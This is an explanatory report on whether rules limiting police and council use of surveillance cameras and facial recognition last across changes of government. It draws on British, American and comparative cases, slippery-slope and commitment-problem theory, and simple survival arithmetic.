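# Do rules on the use of surveillance cameras and facial recognition survive a change of government?

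## Rules on use, limits on capability, and what it means for a rule to last

Many democracies film their streets, keep large databases of photographs and own software that can match faces between the two. Most govern this equipment with *rules on use*, which say which officials may use it, when, why and against whom, but leave the system in place. A *limit on capability* removes the ability or prevents it from arising. For example, the police do not buy the software, the city takes down its cameras, an agency deletes its photographs, or an engineer blocks the function. Rules on use are usually cheaper, and they let the police keep a tool for purposes that most people accept. But a new government inherits both the working system and the power to rewrite many of the rules. Britain, the United States, Hungary, France and Germany all offer evidence on whether the rules survive. The answer also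 bears on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks and go into many products, because lawmakers there face the same choice between regulating uses and regulating the systems.

Ordinary street cameras can need little change before they can be used to search for a named person, as a borough in west London shows. In July 2024 Hammersmith and Fulham had more than 2,000 cameras and was halfway through a £5.4 million upgrade. Biometric Update's *Hammersmith and Fulham builds on largest CCTV network per person in UK* listed the cameras' purposes, including preventing street crime and illegal dumping, and reported that the official in charge had ruled out facial recognition. In September 2025, with no borough election in between, the council announced that it wanted facial recognition after all. The BBC's *Council to introduce facial recognition CCTV* reported that new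 software would automatically search footage from across the existing network. Live facial recognition would follow at ten busy sites if the police agreed. The live cameras were still not running in August 2026, when the council told Liberty Investigates that it had not scrapped the project (*Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras*, 2026).

Some councils don't even need to buy software to use facial recognition. Liberty Investigates found that many new cameras come with it built in, and the buyer chooses which functions to switch on.

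### How facial recognition works

Facial recognition software has three parts, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a study by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. A detector finds a face in an image, crops it and shrinks it, often to 112 by 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show pores or single hairs. A neural network then turns the crop into a list of numbers called a *template*. Finally, a comparator takes two templates and produces a *similarity score*, often on a scale from 0 to 1. It produces a score rather than a yes or no because light, expression, the angle of the head and camera noise change the template from one photograph of a face to the next.

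Somebody therefore has to set a *threshold*, the score that counts as high enough for a match. In live use, a score above it produces an *alert*, as the College of Policing's *Terminology* defines the word for forces in England and Wales. A lower threshold finds more of the people the police are looking for but also flags more of the wrong people. A threshold means little outside the product it was set for. Police in Delhi treat 80% similarity as a match, and *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) points out that, with no body setting a standard, 80% could mean very different things in different systems. A rule that fixes a threshold may need rewriting whenever the police change supplier.

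A live system looks for the faces on a *watchlist*. When it flags a passer-by who is not on the list, that is a false alert, and the number of false alerts depends on how many comparisons the system makes. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that two British forces use. At a threshold of 0.6, Computer Weekly reported, one passer-by in 6,000 would falsely match a watchlist of 10,000 images, and one in 60,000 would falsely match a list of 1,000. Both figures work out at one error in 60 million single comparisons, which gives a rough formula:

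expected false alerts ≈ (people scanned × images on the watchlist) ÷ 60,000,000

Real deployments look much like this. McMillan's *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US* (2026), a newsletter article, reports two operations in Peterborough in which police scanned 56,534 faces against lists of just under 600 people. The formula predicts about 0.5 false alerts. The system raised ten alerts and officers confirmed nine, so at most one was false. With 10,000 images on the list, the formula predicts about nine false alerts for the same crowd. The system also misses some people who are on the list. A British government factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), puts the chance of spotting them at 89%.

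An operator can change the length of the watchlist or the match threshold without altering the cameras. If a rule requires only "necessary and proportionate" use, its wording will stay the same when those settings change.

Police use the software in three ways, and a rule about one may leave the others alone.

- *Live facial recognition* compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist in real time. As Negri, Hupont and Gomez (2024), in *Face Recognition*, stress, it processes the face of everyone who walks by, wanted or not.
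- *Retrospective facial recognition* searches a stored photo database for a face taken from earlier footage or a photograph. The operator can set the threshold and also how many of the top matches the search returns, as the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) explains. Picture quality matters a great deal. The best algorithms of 2023 found the right person in 99.9% of searches of 12 million police mugshots, according to the National Academies, but accuracy falls off sharply when the subject is not posing for the camera.
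- *Operator-initiated facial recognition* means that an officer photographs a person with a handheld device to check their identity on the spot.

The public accepts some uses of facial recognition more readily than others. In a survey of 3,920 adults that the Home Office cited in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), 1% thought retrospective use was never acceptable, compared with 8% for live use to fight crime and 11% for identity checks by an officer.

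### The range of controls

Negri and colleagues list four ways the authorities can respond to a threat in a public place: do nothing, send officers, have people watch the cameras, or add face recognition to the cameras. The last step is mostly a software change, and a government that wants to prevent or limit it can choose among controls that differ greatly in strength.

Conditions on use are the weakest kind of rule. They let the police run the system if, for example, the crime is serious enough or an officer of a certain rank signs a form. The system stays ready to run, so a later government that wants to use it more only has to loosen the condition.

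The next kind of rule is a ban on one use. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) records that San Francisco and Boston have banned facial recognition for law enforcement, and *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies* (2022) adds Somerville, Massachusetts, and the state of Maine, which prohibit most government use. If the cameras stay, a city ban on police facial recognition limits use but not capability. The cameras keep recording, the police keep their arrest photographs, and vendors keep selling the software. If the ban were repealed, the police could even search any footage they had kept from the years it was in force.

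A ban on acquisition is the first control that limits the capability itself. Like a rule on use, it is only a text, and a new government can repeal it with the same vote. But that government then has to find the money, run a tender and train staff, which gives opponents time to act.

Deleting data goes further, though how far depends on which data is deleted. After a $650 million settlement under an Illinois privacy law, Facebook deleted more than a billion face templates. Anyone who still has the photographs and the software can make the templates again, which takes a tenth of a second to a few seconds each on an ordinary server processor. Deleting the photographs is much harder to reverse, because a successor has to collect them again. British police delete the biometric data of passers-by who do not match the watchlist, and they destroy the watchlist after each live operation. This reduces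 what a later government would inherit from past operations but does not prevent new ones.

Removing the hardware is the strongest control, because a successor would have to buy the cameras again and install them in full view of residents. But the city also loses uses that nobody minded, such as finding out who caused a crash. Switching off a function is a much weaker control, close to a condition on use, since the next administrator can switch it back on.

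### Who can change a rule

Rules on use come in several legal forms, and the people who can alter them differ accordingly.

| Form | Who writes it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal policy | A police force, agency or council department | Its own leadership, often without a public announcement |
| Departmental directive | A minister or the head of a department | The next minister or head, by signature |
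| Statutory code | Usually a minister, under a power in an act | The minister, usually after consultation and with some role for parliament |
| Act of parliament, state law or city ordinance | The legislature or city council | A majority in the same body; a state can often override its cities |
| Constitutional or treaty right | The makers of a constitution, or the states that sign a treaty | A special majority, or withdrawal from the treaty; courts can also shift its meaning |

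The rows partly overlap. The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), for example, is a treaty, but British courts apply it through the Human Rights Act 1998, which an ordinary majority in Parliament could repeal. Even then, Britain would still have obligations to the other member states under the treaty until it left the Convention.

Most systems are also governed by several forms of rule at once. According to the Home Office, a resident of Croydon, in south London, who wanted to know the basis for live facial recognition on the high street would have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and the local force's policy and assessments. The texts that are hardest to change tend to be general. The details that determine whose face goes on a watchlist are in lower-level documents, which can be changed with fewer people's agreement. A new statute does not necessarily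 alter this. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) commits the British government to a statutory framework with an independent oversight body. But the government will develop the code of practice that sets the standards for police, in consultation with that body, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

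### Four tests of whether a rule has lasted

"The rule is still there" can mean several things, so each case needs four tests.

*Formal survival* asks whether the text remains in force. This is the easiest to check, and on its own it says little.

*Survival in substance* means that the rule still prevents what it was written to prevent. Suppose a city lets its staff keep street footage for thirty days. When somebody had to watch the recordings, the rule protected nearly everyone, because nobody had the time. Once software can search thirty days of footage from 2,000 cameras for one face, the rule protects very few people, even though its wording hasn't changed.

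*Compliance while in force* refers to whether officials obeyed the rule. A rule may outlive several governments because it doesn't stop anyone from doing what they want. Evidence on compliance is patchy because it comes from logs, inspections and lawsuits, and a lack of known breaches may only mean that no one looked.

The fourth test is *whether the permitted uses widened*. A rule can stay in force, and officials can follow it exactly, while the list of uses it allows grows. This is usually called *function creep*, the spread of a system or data set to purposes that nobody agreed to when it was adopted. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Each step looks like a continuation of existing use, but together the steps produce a different system that deserves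 its own debate. An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, objects that such definitions treat creep as an exception, when the possibility of adding functions is a core feature of these systems. Hammersmith and Fulham fits the essay's view rather well. If widening is normal, finding that uses widened under a new government proves little unless we know how fast they were widening under the old one.

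A rule can fail a test of whether it lasts without anyone having done wrong. Voters can change a government in order to change its policies, and someone who backs a party because it promises more facial recognition has no complaint when that party wins and repeals a restriction. Open revision differs from evasion, where officials act against the text of a rule or stretch its meaning, and from quiet removal, where they drop a rule without announcing it. A revision is open if a body with the authority to change the rule did so in public, before practice changed.

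Hammersmith and Fulham meets that standard because it published its plan before the live cameras ran, and it reversed only an assurance. Preston and North Tyneside are harder to classify. The two councils, both in northern England, have facial recognition enabled on 130 and 193 cameras respectively. Neither consulted residents first, though North Tyneside did issue a press release. Anyone who looked could have found out, but a local councillor told Liberty Investigates that the council had not been clear about what the cameras were. Revising a rule openly is better for democracy than evading it, but it may make no difference to the person walking past, and where the cameras are already running, an open repeal can take effect the same day.

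A "change of government" can be a new party in power, a new administration or a new local council. The local level matters because councils own many of the cameras and American cities write their own bans. A rule dropped soon after an election might have been dropped anyway. Hammersmith and Fulham, for example, went from ruling out facial recognition to planning for it in fourteen months without an election. To find out whether a rule was already going to be dropped, the first thing to check is the outgoing government's own plans.

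## Why a rule on use might or might not outlast the government that made it

People who favour rules on use generally think that data collection is valuable and will continue anyway, so the law should concentrate on what officials do with the data. Critics reply that once a system is in place, each further use becomes cheaper and more tempting. The dispute began in American privacy law and was only partly about changes of government. But it matters here because a rule that depends on officials' restraint also has to work under officials chosen by later governments.

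### The case for regulating use

The law professor Orin Kerr (2011) makes his case in *Use Restrictions and the Future of Surveillance Law* through an invented programme called MONITOR. Terrorists threaten the subways of five American cities in 2030, and the federal government makes every passenger enter with a card that only their fingerprint activates. A central computer stores each entry and exit and marks riders green, yellow (let them in but follow them) or red (keep them out). When four men on a watchlist enter the Chicago network within minutes of each other, the system helps police find them and three others carrying bomb materials. Then the FBI asks to use the fingerprints to solve old crimes. The president agrees, for serious crimes only, but the data soon help to solve cases of mail fraud and tax evasion as well as murders. One employee flags his wife as yellow to see where she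 goes. Another loses a laptop holding millions of fingerprint records.

Kerr still thinks some such programme was necessary. He divides computer surveillance into four stages: collecting data, processing it by machine, showing the results to an official inside the programme, and disclosing them outside it. American law has mostly regulated the first stage, because the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, was a response to officers breaking into homes. Computers can combine many records that reveal little individually and reach conclusions that once required much more intrusive methods, but only if the government collects widely. Kerr therefore argues that the law should allow collection where the threat is serious enough and strictly limit the later stages, with harsh penalties. Some such limits already exist. For example, the American tax authority generally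 doesn't give tax returns to the FBI for criminal investigations.

Three years later, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers advising President Obama, reached a similar conclusion on technical grounds in *Big Data and Privacy* (2014). A camera records more than its owner needs, and nobody can tell at the time what later software will find in the footage or what other data someone will combine it with. Limits on collection would therefore have to cover dangers that nobody can yet describe, and the council thought that enforcing them would take "severe and economically damaging measures". It also doubted that deletion would work, because copies spread, and advised policymakers to assume that data, once created, are permanent.

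The council considered a use easier to regulate because it is a specific event in which somebody acts on the data and may harm somebody else. Software can help by tagging data with its source and the uses the rules allow, and by logging each search so that auditors can find violations. But the council insisted that these tools work only if the law also punishes violators.

A surveillance system can remain useful under rules of this kind. From 2014, the US government needed a court's approval to search the National Security Agency's bulk database of phone records. An essay on Lawfare reports no evidence that this hindered the agency's work.

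Neither argument explains what keeps the rule in place. Kerr thinks that a flat ban on giving MONITOR data to criminal investigators could prevent its use from spreading to lesser crimes. He wants Congress to write the ban because he doubts that courts will read limits on use into the Fourth Amendment, and because Congress can put the limits in the same statute that authorises the collection. But a later Congress can remove them. Limits can also loosen without a change of government, as in Kerr's own story, where the president who set up the programme also widened it. And if data are permanent, as the council claims, a rule on the use of footage has to last as long as the footage does, under every government that holds a copy.

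### How installed cameras change the vote

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), Eugene Volokh explains how a first decision can make a second one more likely even if nobody changes their mind. He calls one version the *cost-lowering* slippery slope and illustrates it with a proposal to put police cameras on street lamps. The first decision is to install cameras, erase the tapes every day and use no facial recognition. The second is to add facial recognition and keep the tapes. In his hypothetical electorate, 30% of the people who like either plan in principle still oppose it because cameras are expensive.

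| What voters prefer | Share in principle | Share willing to pay for new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| No cameras | 20% | (not applicable) |
| A: cameras only | 20% | 14% |
| B: cameras, facial recognition and stored tapes | 60% | 42% |

Volokh assumes that a proposal needs 55% to pass, because legislatures have hurdles such as a second chamber. At the start, B would get 42% and fail. A would pass with 56%, because the 14% who want only cameras would join the 42% who want everything. A few years later, the cameras are up and the money is spent. B now adds no extra cost and passes with 60%, so the 14% have helped to bring about the result they liked least.

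Facial recognition is also hard to remove once it is running, because only 40% of these voters then want it removed. A new government could win an election on other issues and find that the votes for B already existed.

Volokh mentions two options for people who want surveillance cameras without more intrusive uses such as facial recognition. One is a constitutional barrier to those uses. The other is to buy cameras that would be very expensive to convert, which limits what a government can do with them. The second option is becoming harder because many new cameras come with facial recognition built in, as Liberty Investigates found in Britain.

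An early decision can make later ones easier as well as cheaper. Volokh suggests asking what information, tools, experience and legal powers a decision will give the government, and what each would make easier later. A police force that has run live cameras for five years has trained operators and a supplier it knows, and its lawyers have already defended the system. This makes an extension less risky for the next minister.

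Other slippery slopes work through people's attitudes. People may assume a practice is acceptable because it is legal, or ignore a change because it is small. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article, argues that small intrusions gradually condition people to being watched. It points out that CCTV, once feared as the "death of privacy", is now found on any street corner. Function creep, as Koops describes it, can happen without a vote. A rule that requires a vote on changes to a system protects little if nobody regards the new use as a change.

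Volokh's electorate shows that a slope of this kind is possible, but not how common such slopes are. With different preferences, the voters would pass A and reject B. His historical evidence is suggestive at best. Governments in England, New York City and Australia confiscated some guns after requiring owners to register them, but he accepts that nobody can be sure the registers helped cause the confiscations. A society also cannot refuse every first step. Volokh notes that it has to accept a police force, although some police forces have ended up serving a police state.

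### The case for a ban

Hartzog, a law professor, and Selinger, a philosopher, go further in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* and argue that facial recognition is a first step no society should take. They compare it to the Trojan horse because people accept it for sorting photographs and finding missing people, and governments end up with a tool of control. In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog adds that even harmless uses make the technology seem normal, and that current American law speeds up the move towards mass surveillance. If that is right, rules that separate good uses from bad ones may make the bad ones more likely.

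Selinger and Hartzog (2020) single out faces in *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* because police can photograph them from a distance, in a crowd, without touching anyone. A person who covers their face also attracts more suspicion than one who wears gloves. Governments already have the pictures, too. The FBI could search about 640 million photographs, including passport and driving licence photos, but had only 145 million fingerprint records. A new administration that wanted to identify protesters could start with those photographs.

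They also argue that accurate software could be more dangerous than faulty software, because those in power would want to use it more often. Accuracy also affects how long rules last, because a legislature that restricts facial recognition for misidentifying people, especially women and people of colour, loses its stated reason when a supplier fixes the errors. A restriction meant to protect people's freedom to go to a protest or a church without the police knowing would still have its reason.

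The ban they supported was a bill in Congress that would have stopped federal agencies from using the technology and withheld some federal money from state and local police in places that didn't pass their own restrictions. Legally, this is another rule on use, as open to repeal as anything Kerr proposed. Its advantage is that police who have never used facial recognition have no contracts to protect and no solved cases to point to. A successor government then has to argue for the whole expense, which in Volokh's example is the difference between 42% and 60%.

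A ban, however, also takes away uses the public likes, which a narrower rule could allow. Selinger and Hartzog believe that society would be better off on the whole without the technology, but the Home Office's survey of British adults showed that many people disagree. A total ban with so little support would be easy for the next government to repeal, and a narrower rule might last longer because fewer people would want to repeal it.

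### Binding a successor

A government that wants to use the cameras now can't guarantee that nobody will misuse them later, because the next government will have the same powers and can undo most of what this one has done. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. Terry Moe built a theory of public agencies around it in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989). The people who create an agency know that their opponents may one day run it, which Moe calls political uncertainty. So they protect it with detailed procedures, fixed criteria and independent boards, even when these make the agency work less well for them.

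A government can limit cameras and facial recognition to purposes listed in statute, have an independent commissioner supervise their use, or add an expiry clause so that the power ends unless the legislature renews it. Each makes misuse harder but also slows ordinary use. The most restrictive option is not to buy facial recognition software at all. The government then gives up the benefits now so that its successor does not inherit the ability.

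Installed equipment makes the commitment problem worse in two ways. Changing course is cheaper, because a successor has to change only the text of the rule and doesn't have to pay for a new system. The successor also inherits any footage kept from the years of the strict rule, even if the earlier government followed that rule throughout.

Governments also tend to write such rules at the wrong moment. A party has good reason to limit what its successor can do when it expects to lose the next election, but by then it may no longer have the votes. While it still has a large majority, it may see little reason to restrain a police force it expects to go on supervising.

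### What holds a rule in place

Still, changing a rule takes effort, and governments have many other things to do. Political scientists call the places where somebody can stop a change, such as a second chamber or a president's signature, *veto points*. Volokh's 55% threshold stands in for them. If loosening the camera rule had required 61%, facial recognition would have failed even after the cameras were up. But veto points also protect a loose rule once it is in force. Only 40% of these voters favour restoring the old rule, which is less than even a simple majority.

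Courts can block a change that has enough votes to pass, at least where a constitution or treaty gives them a right to enforce. Volokh argues that a firm right can also make modest surveillance easier to agree on, because voters who want plain cameras no longer have to fear what will follow. Whether American courts will recognize such a right is less clear. Kerr expected little from them. Selinger and Hartzog are more hopeful and cite *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court held that people keep some constitutional protection when they go out in public. Courts also need somebody to bring a case, which is difficult for people who don't know that the police searched for their face.

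Agencies and the public can also come to depend on a rule. Police forces train officers in it and design their forms around it, and prosecutors may worry that a breach will lose them a conviction. But officers come to depend on the technology as well, and a detective who solved a case with it can tell the minister about that case. Most people the rule protects have no such example to give, because nobody looked them up.

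Research on American government programmes gives a rough baseline for the effect of party change. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed every federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003, and distinguished programmes that died from those that Congress only restructured. They found that a programme was more vulnerable when the party make-up of Congress differed from that of the Congress that created it.

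The comparison with programmes fits the cameras better than the rules on their use. A camera network is much like a programme, with a budget, staff and suppliers who will lobby to keep it. A rule on use usually has none of these, which is a reason to expect it to be easier to remove than the typical programme. But removing it saves hardly any money, so a government looking for cuts has no particular reason to target it.

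### How the risks add up over several governments

Even a fairly sturdy rule may not last long if it has to survive one government after another. The numbers that follow are an illustration and not estimates for any real rule. Suppose that each change of government removes a rule with probability 0.2, independently of what happened before. The chance that it survives four changes is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

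If each change of government removes a rule with probability 0.6, the rule's chance of surviving four changes is 0.4 to the fourth power, or about 0.03. The first rule will probably survive any single change of government, but it will more likely than not be gone after four.

Real rules differ in how much risk they face, and this changes the result. Suppose half of all rules face a risk of 0.05 at each change of government and the other half a risk of 0.35. The average is still 0.2, but about 50% of the rules now survive four changes, and roughly four out of five survivors come from the lower-risk half. A rule that has already outlived several governments is therefore more likely to survive the next change than a new one. But it is a poor guide to how new rules will do, because most of the weaker rules made at the same time have disappeared.

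Governments sometimes restore rules as well. Let each change loosen a strict rule with probability 0.3 and tighten a loose one with probability 0.1. In the long run, the share of time under the strict rule, *s*, settles where the two movements balance:

0.3 × *s* = 0.1 × (1 − *s*), so *s* = 0.25

In the long run, the strict rule is in force a quarter of the time, however strict the rule was at the start. The approach to that level is gradual. After four changes of government, a rule that began strict has a 0.35 probability of being in force, but only a 0.24 probability of having held without a break. A break matters for stored data because one loose period is enough for officials to search years of footage, and restoring the rule doesn't undo the search.

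These figures cover only whether the rule is in force, not how long people are exposed once it is gone. A limit on capability has a clear advantage in the length of exposure. Suppose governments serve five-year terms and rebuilding a missing system takes three years.

| What the new government does | Years of use if the system is in place | Years of use if it must rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Repeals the limit on its first day, serves one term | 5 | 2 |
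| Needs a year to repeal it before it can start, serves one term | 4 | 1 |
| Repeals the limit on its first day, serves two terms | 10 | 7 |

If the chance of loosening is 0.3, the delay cuts the expected exposure in the first term after a change of government from 1.5 years to 0.6. The delay may also deter a government from loosening the rule, because it would pay for the whole system and get only two years of use before the next election. If this deterrent cut the chance of loosening from 0.3 to 0.1, the strict rule would hold half the time in the long run instead of a quarter. But a delay gives much less protection against a government that wins several elections in a row.

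This all depends on the delay lasting three years, and many limits on capability would delay a successor government for much less time. With fast software, a thousand server processors could rebuild a billion deleted face templates in little more than a day. Switching on a function that a camera already has may take even less time. A three-year delay is more plausible when the successor has to put up cameras across a city or collect photographs again from the people they show.

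### When a rule is in force but does little

In the arithmetic, a rule counts as working for as long as it is in force. Many rules don't work that long, judging by a comparison of six AI systems by Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*. They chose systems with credible evidence of AI used for surveillance, predictive policing or information control. They also wanted a range of political regimes and enough public information in English. They then traced each system through ten stages or aspects: the idea, the public justification, procurement, design, links with other systems, testing, launch, oversight, safeguards and current state.

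| System | Where | What it does | State when studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads number plates with a private company's cameras | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Compare passers-by with a watchlist | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Flags welfare applications for possible fraud | Dismantled |
| Lavender | Israel and Gaza | Recommends people as military targets | Reportedly out of use, unconfirmed |
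| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Combines police and other data on residents | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow | Recognises faces in the metro | Expanding |

Sania and colleagues found no clear pattern in how the features that enable authoritarian practices vary with the type of regime, though they had expected large differences. One feature they looked for was *symbolic safeguards*, which are checks that exist on paper but lack real enforcement, so they mainly make a system look legitimate. Flock's police users, for example, have to log a reason for each search, but investigations showed that the reasons were often too vague to tell an auditor anything. The Israeli military said that analysts verified Lavender's targets against international law and its own directives. According to investigative reports, the analysts spent about 20 seconds checking whether the target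 was male. PCAST had hoped that logs and audits would make rules on use enforceable, but that requires users to record informative entries and somebody to act on what the logs show.

A surveillance system can move far from its stated purpose without a change of government. Moscow introduced Sfera as an easier way to pay for the metro, but by 2022 the authorities had used it to identify and detain 141 residents over protests.

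The comparison also suggests that spreading control of a system among many owners has risks as well as benefits. In centralised systems, such as those in Xinjiang and Moscow, few institutions can block the executive. Flock's network is divided among police forces, businesses and neighbourhood associations, so no single official can repurpose all of it by decree. But nobody is clearly responsible for abuse, and informal sharing lets federal agencies get around state limits on number-plate data. Sania and colleagues add that a network with so many owners is hard to dismantle. A new government would have to reach all the owners to tighten the rules, but might need only a few willing partners to get more data.

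Only Amsterdam clearly shut its system down. It did so after a series of bias audits, and officials could cite test results showing that the software did worse than the existing process. Sania and colleagues conclude that governments should set minimum standards before a trial begins, which makes it easier to withdraw without embarrassment. They also advise developers to assume that someone will repurpose a public system, and to build in technical protections rather than rely on users to follow procedures.

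Six chosen cases can't show how often safeguards fail. The systems differ enormously in scale and purpose, much of the technical information is secret, and the researchers deliberately looked for features that enable abuse, leaving those that prevent it for later work. They could easily have missed safeguards that worked. The study also compares systems across countries and doesn't test what happens to a safeguard when an elected government hands over to its opponents. Comparing a single system before and after an election gives better evidence of that.

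## Britain's camera code and the reuse of existing camera and photo records

Britain has governed its street cameras under the same act of Parliament since 2012, and the act has outlasted several governments. The Metropolitan Police put up temporary cameras in Trafalgar Square in the 1960s, according to the Home Office, and video surveillance was widespread in British cities by the time a coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats took office in 2010. The coalition left the cameras in place, and its Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 provided for a Surveillance Camera Code of Practice and a commissioner to encourage operators to follow it. The home secretary, the minister in charge of policing, is responsible for the code.

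### What the code asks of police and councils

The act defines a surveillance camera system broadly. According to William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, the definition covers closed-circuit television, number-plate cameras, other systems for recording or viewing images for surveillance, and systems that store, transmit, process or check those images (Webster (2026), *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*). Speed cameras are exempt. Software that searches old footage for a face seems to fall under this definition without any change to the act. Webster still thinks the definition needs a review, because suppliers can now add facial recognition to number-plate cameras and drones, and because it is "a little disingenuous" to call many of today's systems closed circuits.

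The duty that goes with this broad definition is weak. Police forces and councils must "have regard" to the code, which means they must consider it when deciding how to run their cameras but don't have to follow every part of it. When the government appointed Webster, it described the commissioner's role as promoting compliance (*New Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner announced*). His office visits camera operators to check their practice against the code, and he reports each year to the home secretary and Parliament. He can criticise an operator that ignores the code but cannot force it to comply. Webster wants a future regulator to be able to order an operator to correct a breach, tell it to stop using a system that could seriously harm the public, and seek an injunction if necessary.

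The duty also leaves out shops and householders, although police increasingly use footage from shop cameras and video doorbells. These owners come under general data protection law, which a different regulator enforces. The code does cover councils, which matters because police own very few camera systems themselves. Webster points out that councils and other public bodies run many of the cameras in public spaces and share the footage with police.

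In December 2025 the Home Office proposed a new law on facial recognition and similar technologies that would bind law enforcement bodies, and said it would consider whether everyone else should have "due regard" to it. Oswald, McCartney and colleagues, who research AI in criminal justice, objected in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* that this would create two tiers, in which the police would have to meet a high standard while councils and companies could install unreliable or disproportionate systems. Webster made the same objection and added that the police would then be expected to use the data from those systems. By November 2026 the government had agreed to extend the law to other public services and to write a separate code for businesses.

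The duty is so weak that a new government has little reason to repeal it. A minister can get more cameras, and better software for them, with the code still in force. Even so, the Conservatives tried to abolish the office that promotes the code.

### Abolition, an election and an empty office

The Conservative government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have abolished the commissioner's two roles, for biometrics and for cameras, according to the interim Biometrics Commissioner's valedictory report (2025). The bill had not passed when the parliamentary session ended on 24 May 2024, ahead of the general election, so the office survived the change of government.

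By then the commissioner's office had already prepared to close. Tony Eastaugh became Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner in December 2023 for a limited period, and his annual report for 2023 to 2024 has a section on the work needed to shut the office down. He left out some statistics that earlier reports had included, saying they were available elsewhere. His interim successor published other missing data in October 2025 and said the gap was due to the expected closure. The bill that would have closed the office never became law, but it still reduced what the public could learn about police use of biometrics, at least for a while.

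Eastaugh stepped down in mid-August 2024, about six weeks after Labour won the election. The new government kept his office, but the post was vacant. When he left, his biometric casework was supposed to move to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which oversees covert surveillance. Biometric Update's *UK Biometrics Commissioner's report highlights vacancy in key regulatory role* noted that this transfer also fell through.

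| Period | Biometrics role | Camera role |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to mid-August 2024 | Tony Eastaugh | Tony Eastaugh |
| Mid-August 2024 to June 2025 | Vacant | Vacant |
| July to October 2025 | Francesca Whitelaw (interim) | Vacant |
| From November 2025 | William Webster | William Webster |

For more than fourteen months, no commissioner was responsible for promoting the camera code. The effect is clearer in the commissioner's biometrics role, which involves making decisions as well as giving advice. Police forces must apply to the commissioner to keep certain people's DNA and fingerprints, and under the 2012 act nobody else can consider the applications. Webster inherited a considerable backlog. He wants the law to allow deputies, as it does for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, partly because slow decisions can lead police to keep material longer than they should.

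The Scottish commissioner, Brian Plastow, whose own office is separate, complained of "indecisiveness" in London and of limited independent oversight in England and Wales (Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes Annual Report for England and Wales*). Both main parties contributed to this. The Conservatives proposed abolishing the camera role in a bill that Parliament could debate and amend. Labour took until November 2025 to fill the role, and the vacancy had some of the effects of abolition without anyone having to defend abolition in Parliament. There is no sign that Labour intended this, and it was looking for a permanent commissioner for at least part of the time.

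Keir Starmer's Labour government ended in 2026, but the plans for a new law continued. Shabana Mahmood, his home secretary, also held the post in November 2026. The code was still in force in the middle of that month, according to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). The government intends to replace the commissioner with a single oversight body and publish a new statutory code, but it had not yet laid the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. If the new body isn't ready by November 2027, when Webster's two-year term as commissioner ends, ministers will have to make another appointment or leave the post empty a second time.

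### Who should control the next code

The home secretary controls the present code and is also accountable for the police. Webster would keep and revise the code but suggests transferring control of it to the regulator. A new home secretary who wanted looser rules would then need the regulator's agreement or a change in the law.

He would also put the principles and the definitions of terms such as "seriousness of harm" and "intrusiveness" in an act of Parliament, and list the technologies and their permitted uses in secondary legislation, which ministers can change more easily. He argues that an act written around particular technologies soon goes out of date. The Home Office has reached a similar view of the existing rules on DNA, fingerprints and police photographs, which Parliament wrote before computers could match faces quickly and accurately.

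Privacy International's *Submission to the UK Home Office Consultation on a Legal framework* (2026) recommends the reverse, that the act itself name each technology it covers, so that Parliament would have to amend it to add another. This would make it harder for a later government to add technologies by regulation, but the act might not restrain a technology it failed to name. Webster would address that gap by making surveillance activities an offence unless they meet conditions set in law, as the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 does for certain activities by specified agencies. Police would then need permission for a new activity, instead of being free to try it until somebody objected.

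In November 2026 the government had not yet said which safeguards would go into the act and which into the code, as Webster pointed out.

### Searching the footage of cameras already in place

The first kind of reuse applies new software to footage from existing cameras. Hammersmith and Fulham's plan includes upgrading 500 of its cameras so that software can search their footage for faces, according to Privacy International. Some police forces are also looking at tools that search for clothing and objects. Cumbria Constabulary, for example, has tried one called BriefCam, according to Oswald and colleagues.

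The police case for the software is mostly that it saves time. The Home Office gives the example of a man wanted for a violent offence who was wearing a distinctive jacket. Software can search hundreds of hours of high street footage and work out his route. A detective watching 300 hours at normal speed would need forty working days of seven and a half hours, so in many cases nobody would do it. The Home Office also describes software that monitors live pictures from a place where people have taken their own lives and alerts the police when someone keeps pacing up and down.

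Parliament did not have to change the rules to allow these searches. The police rely on their general common law powers, together with data protection, equality and human rights law. The code applies to the processing of images, but a force that has considered it can still go ahead. The rule now permits more than it did, although its wording has not changed, which is function creep in Koops's sense. Hammersmith and Fulham did publish its plan beforehand.

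A rule that covers only faces would also miss some of this. A jacket is not biometric data, but following one from camera to camera can reveal where its owner went, and the police may learn who he is when he reaches his front door. This is one reason Webster wants the new law to cover the tracking of objects, as do Oswald and colleagues.

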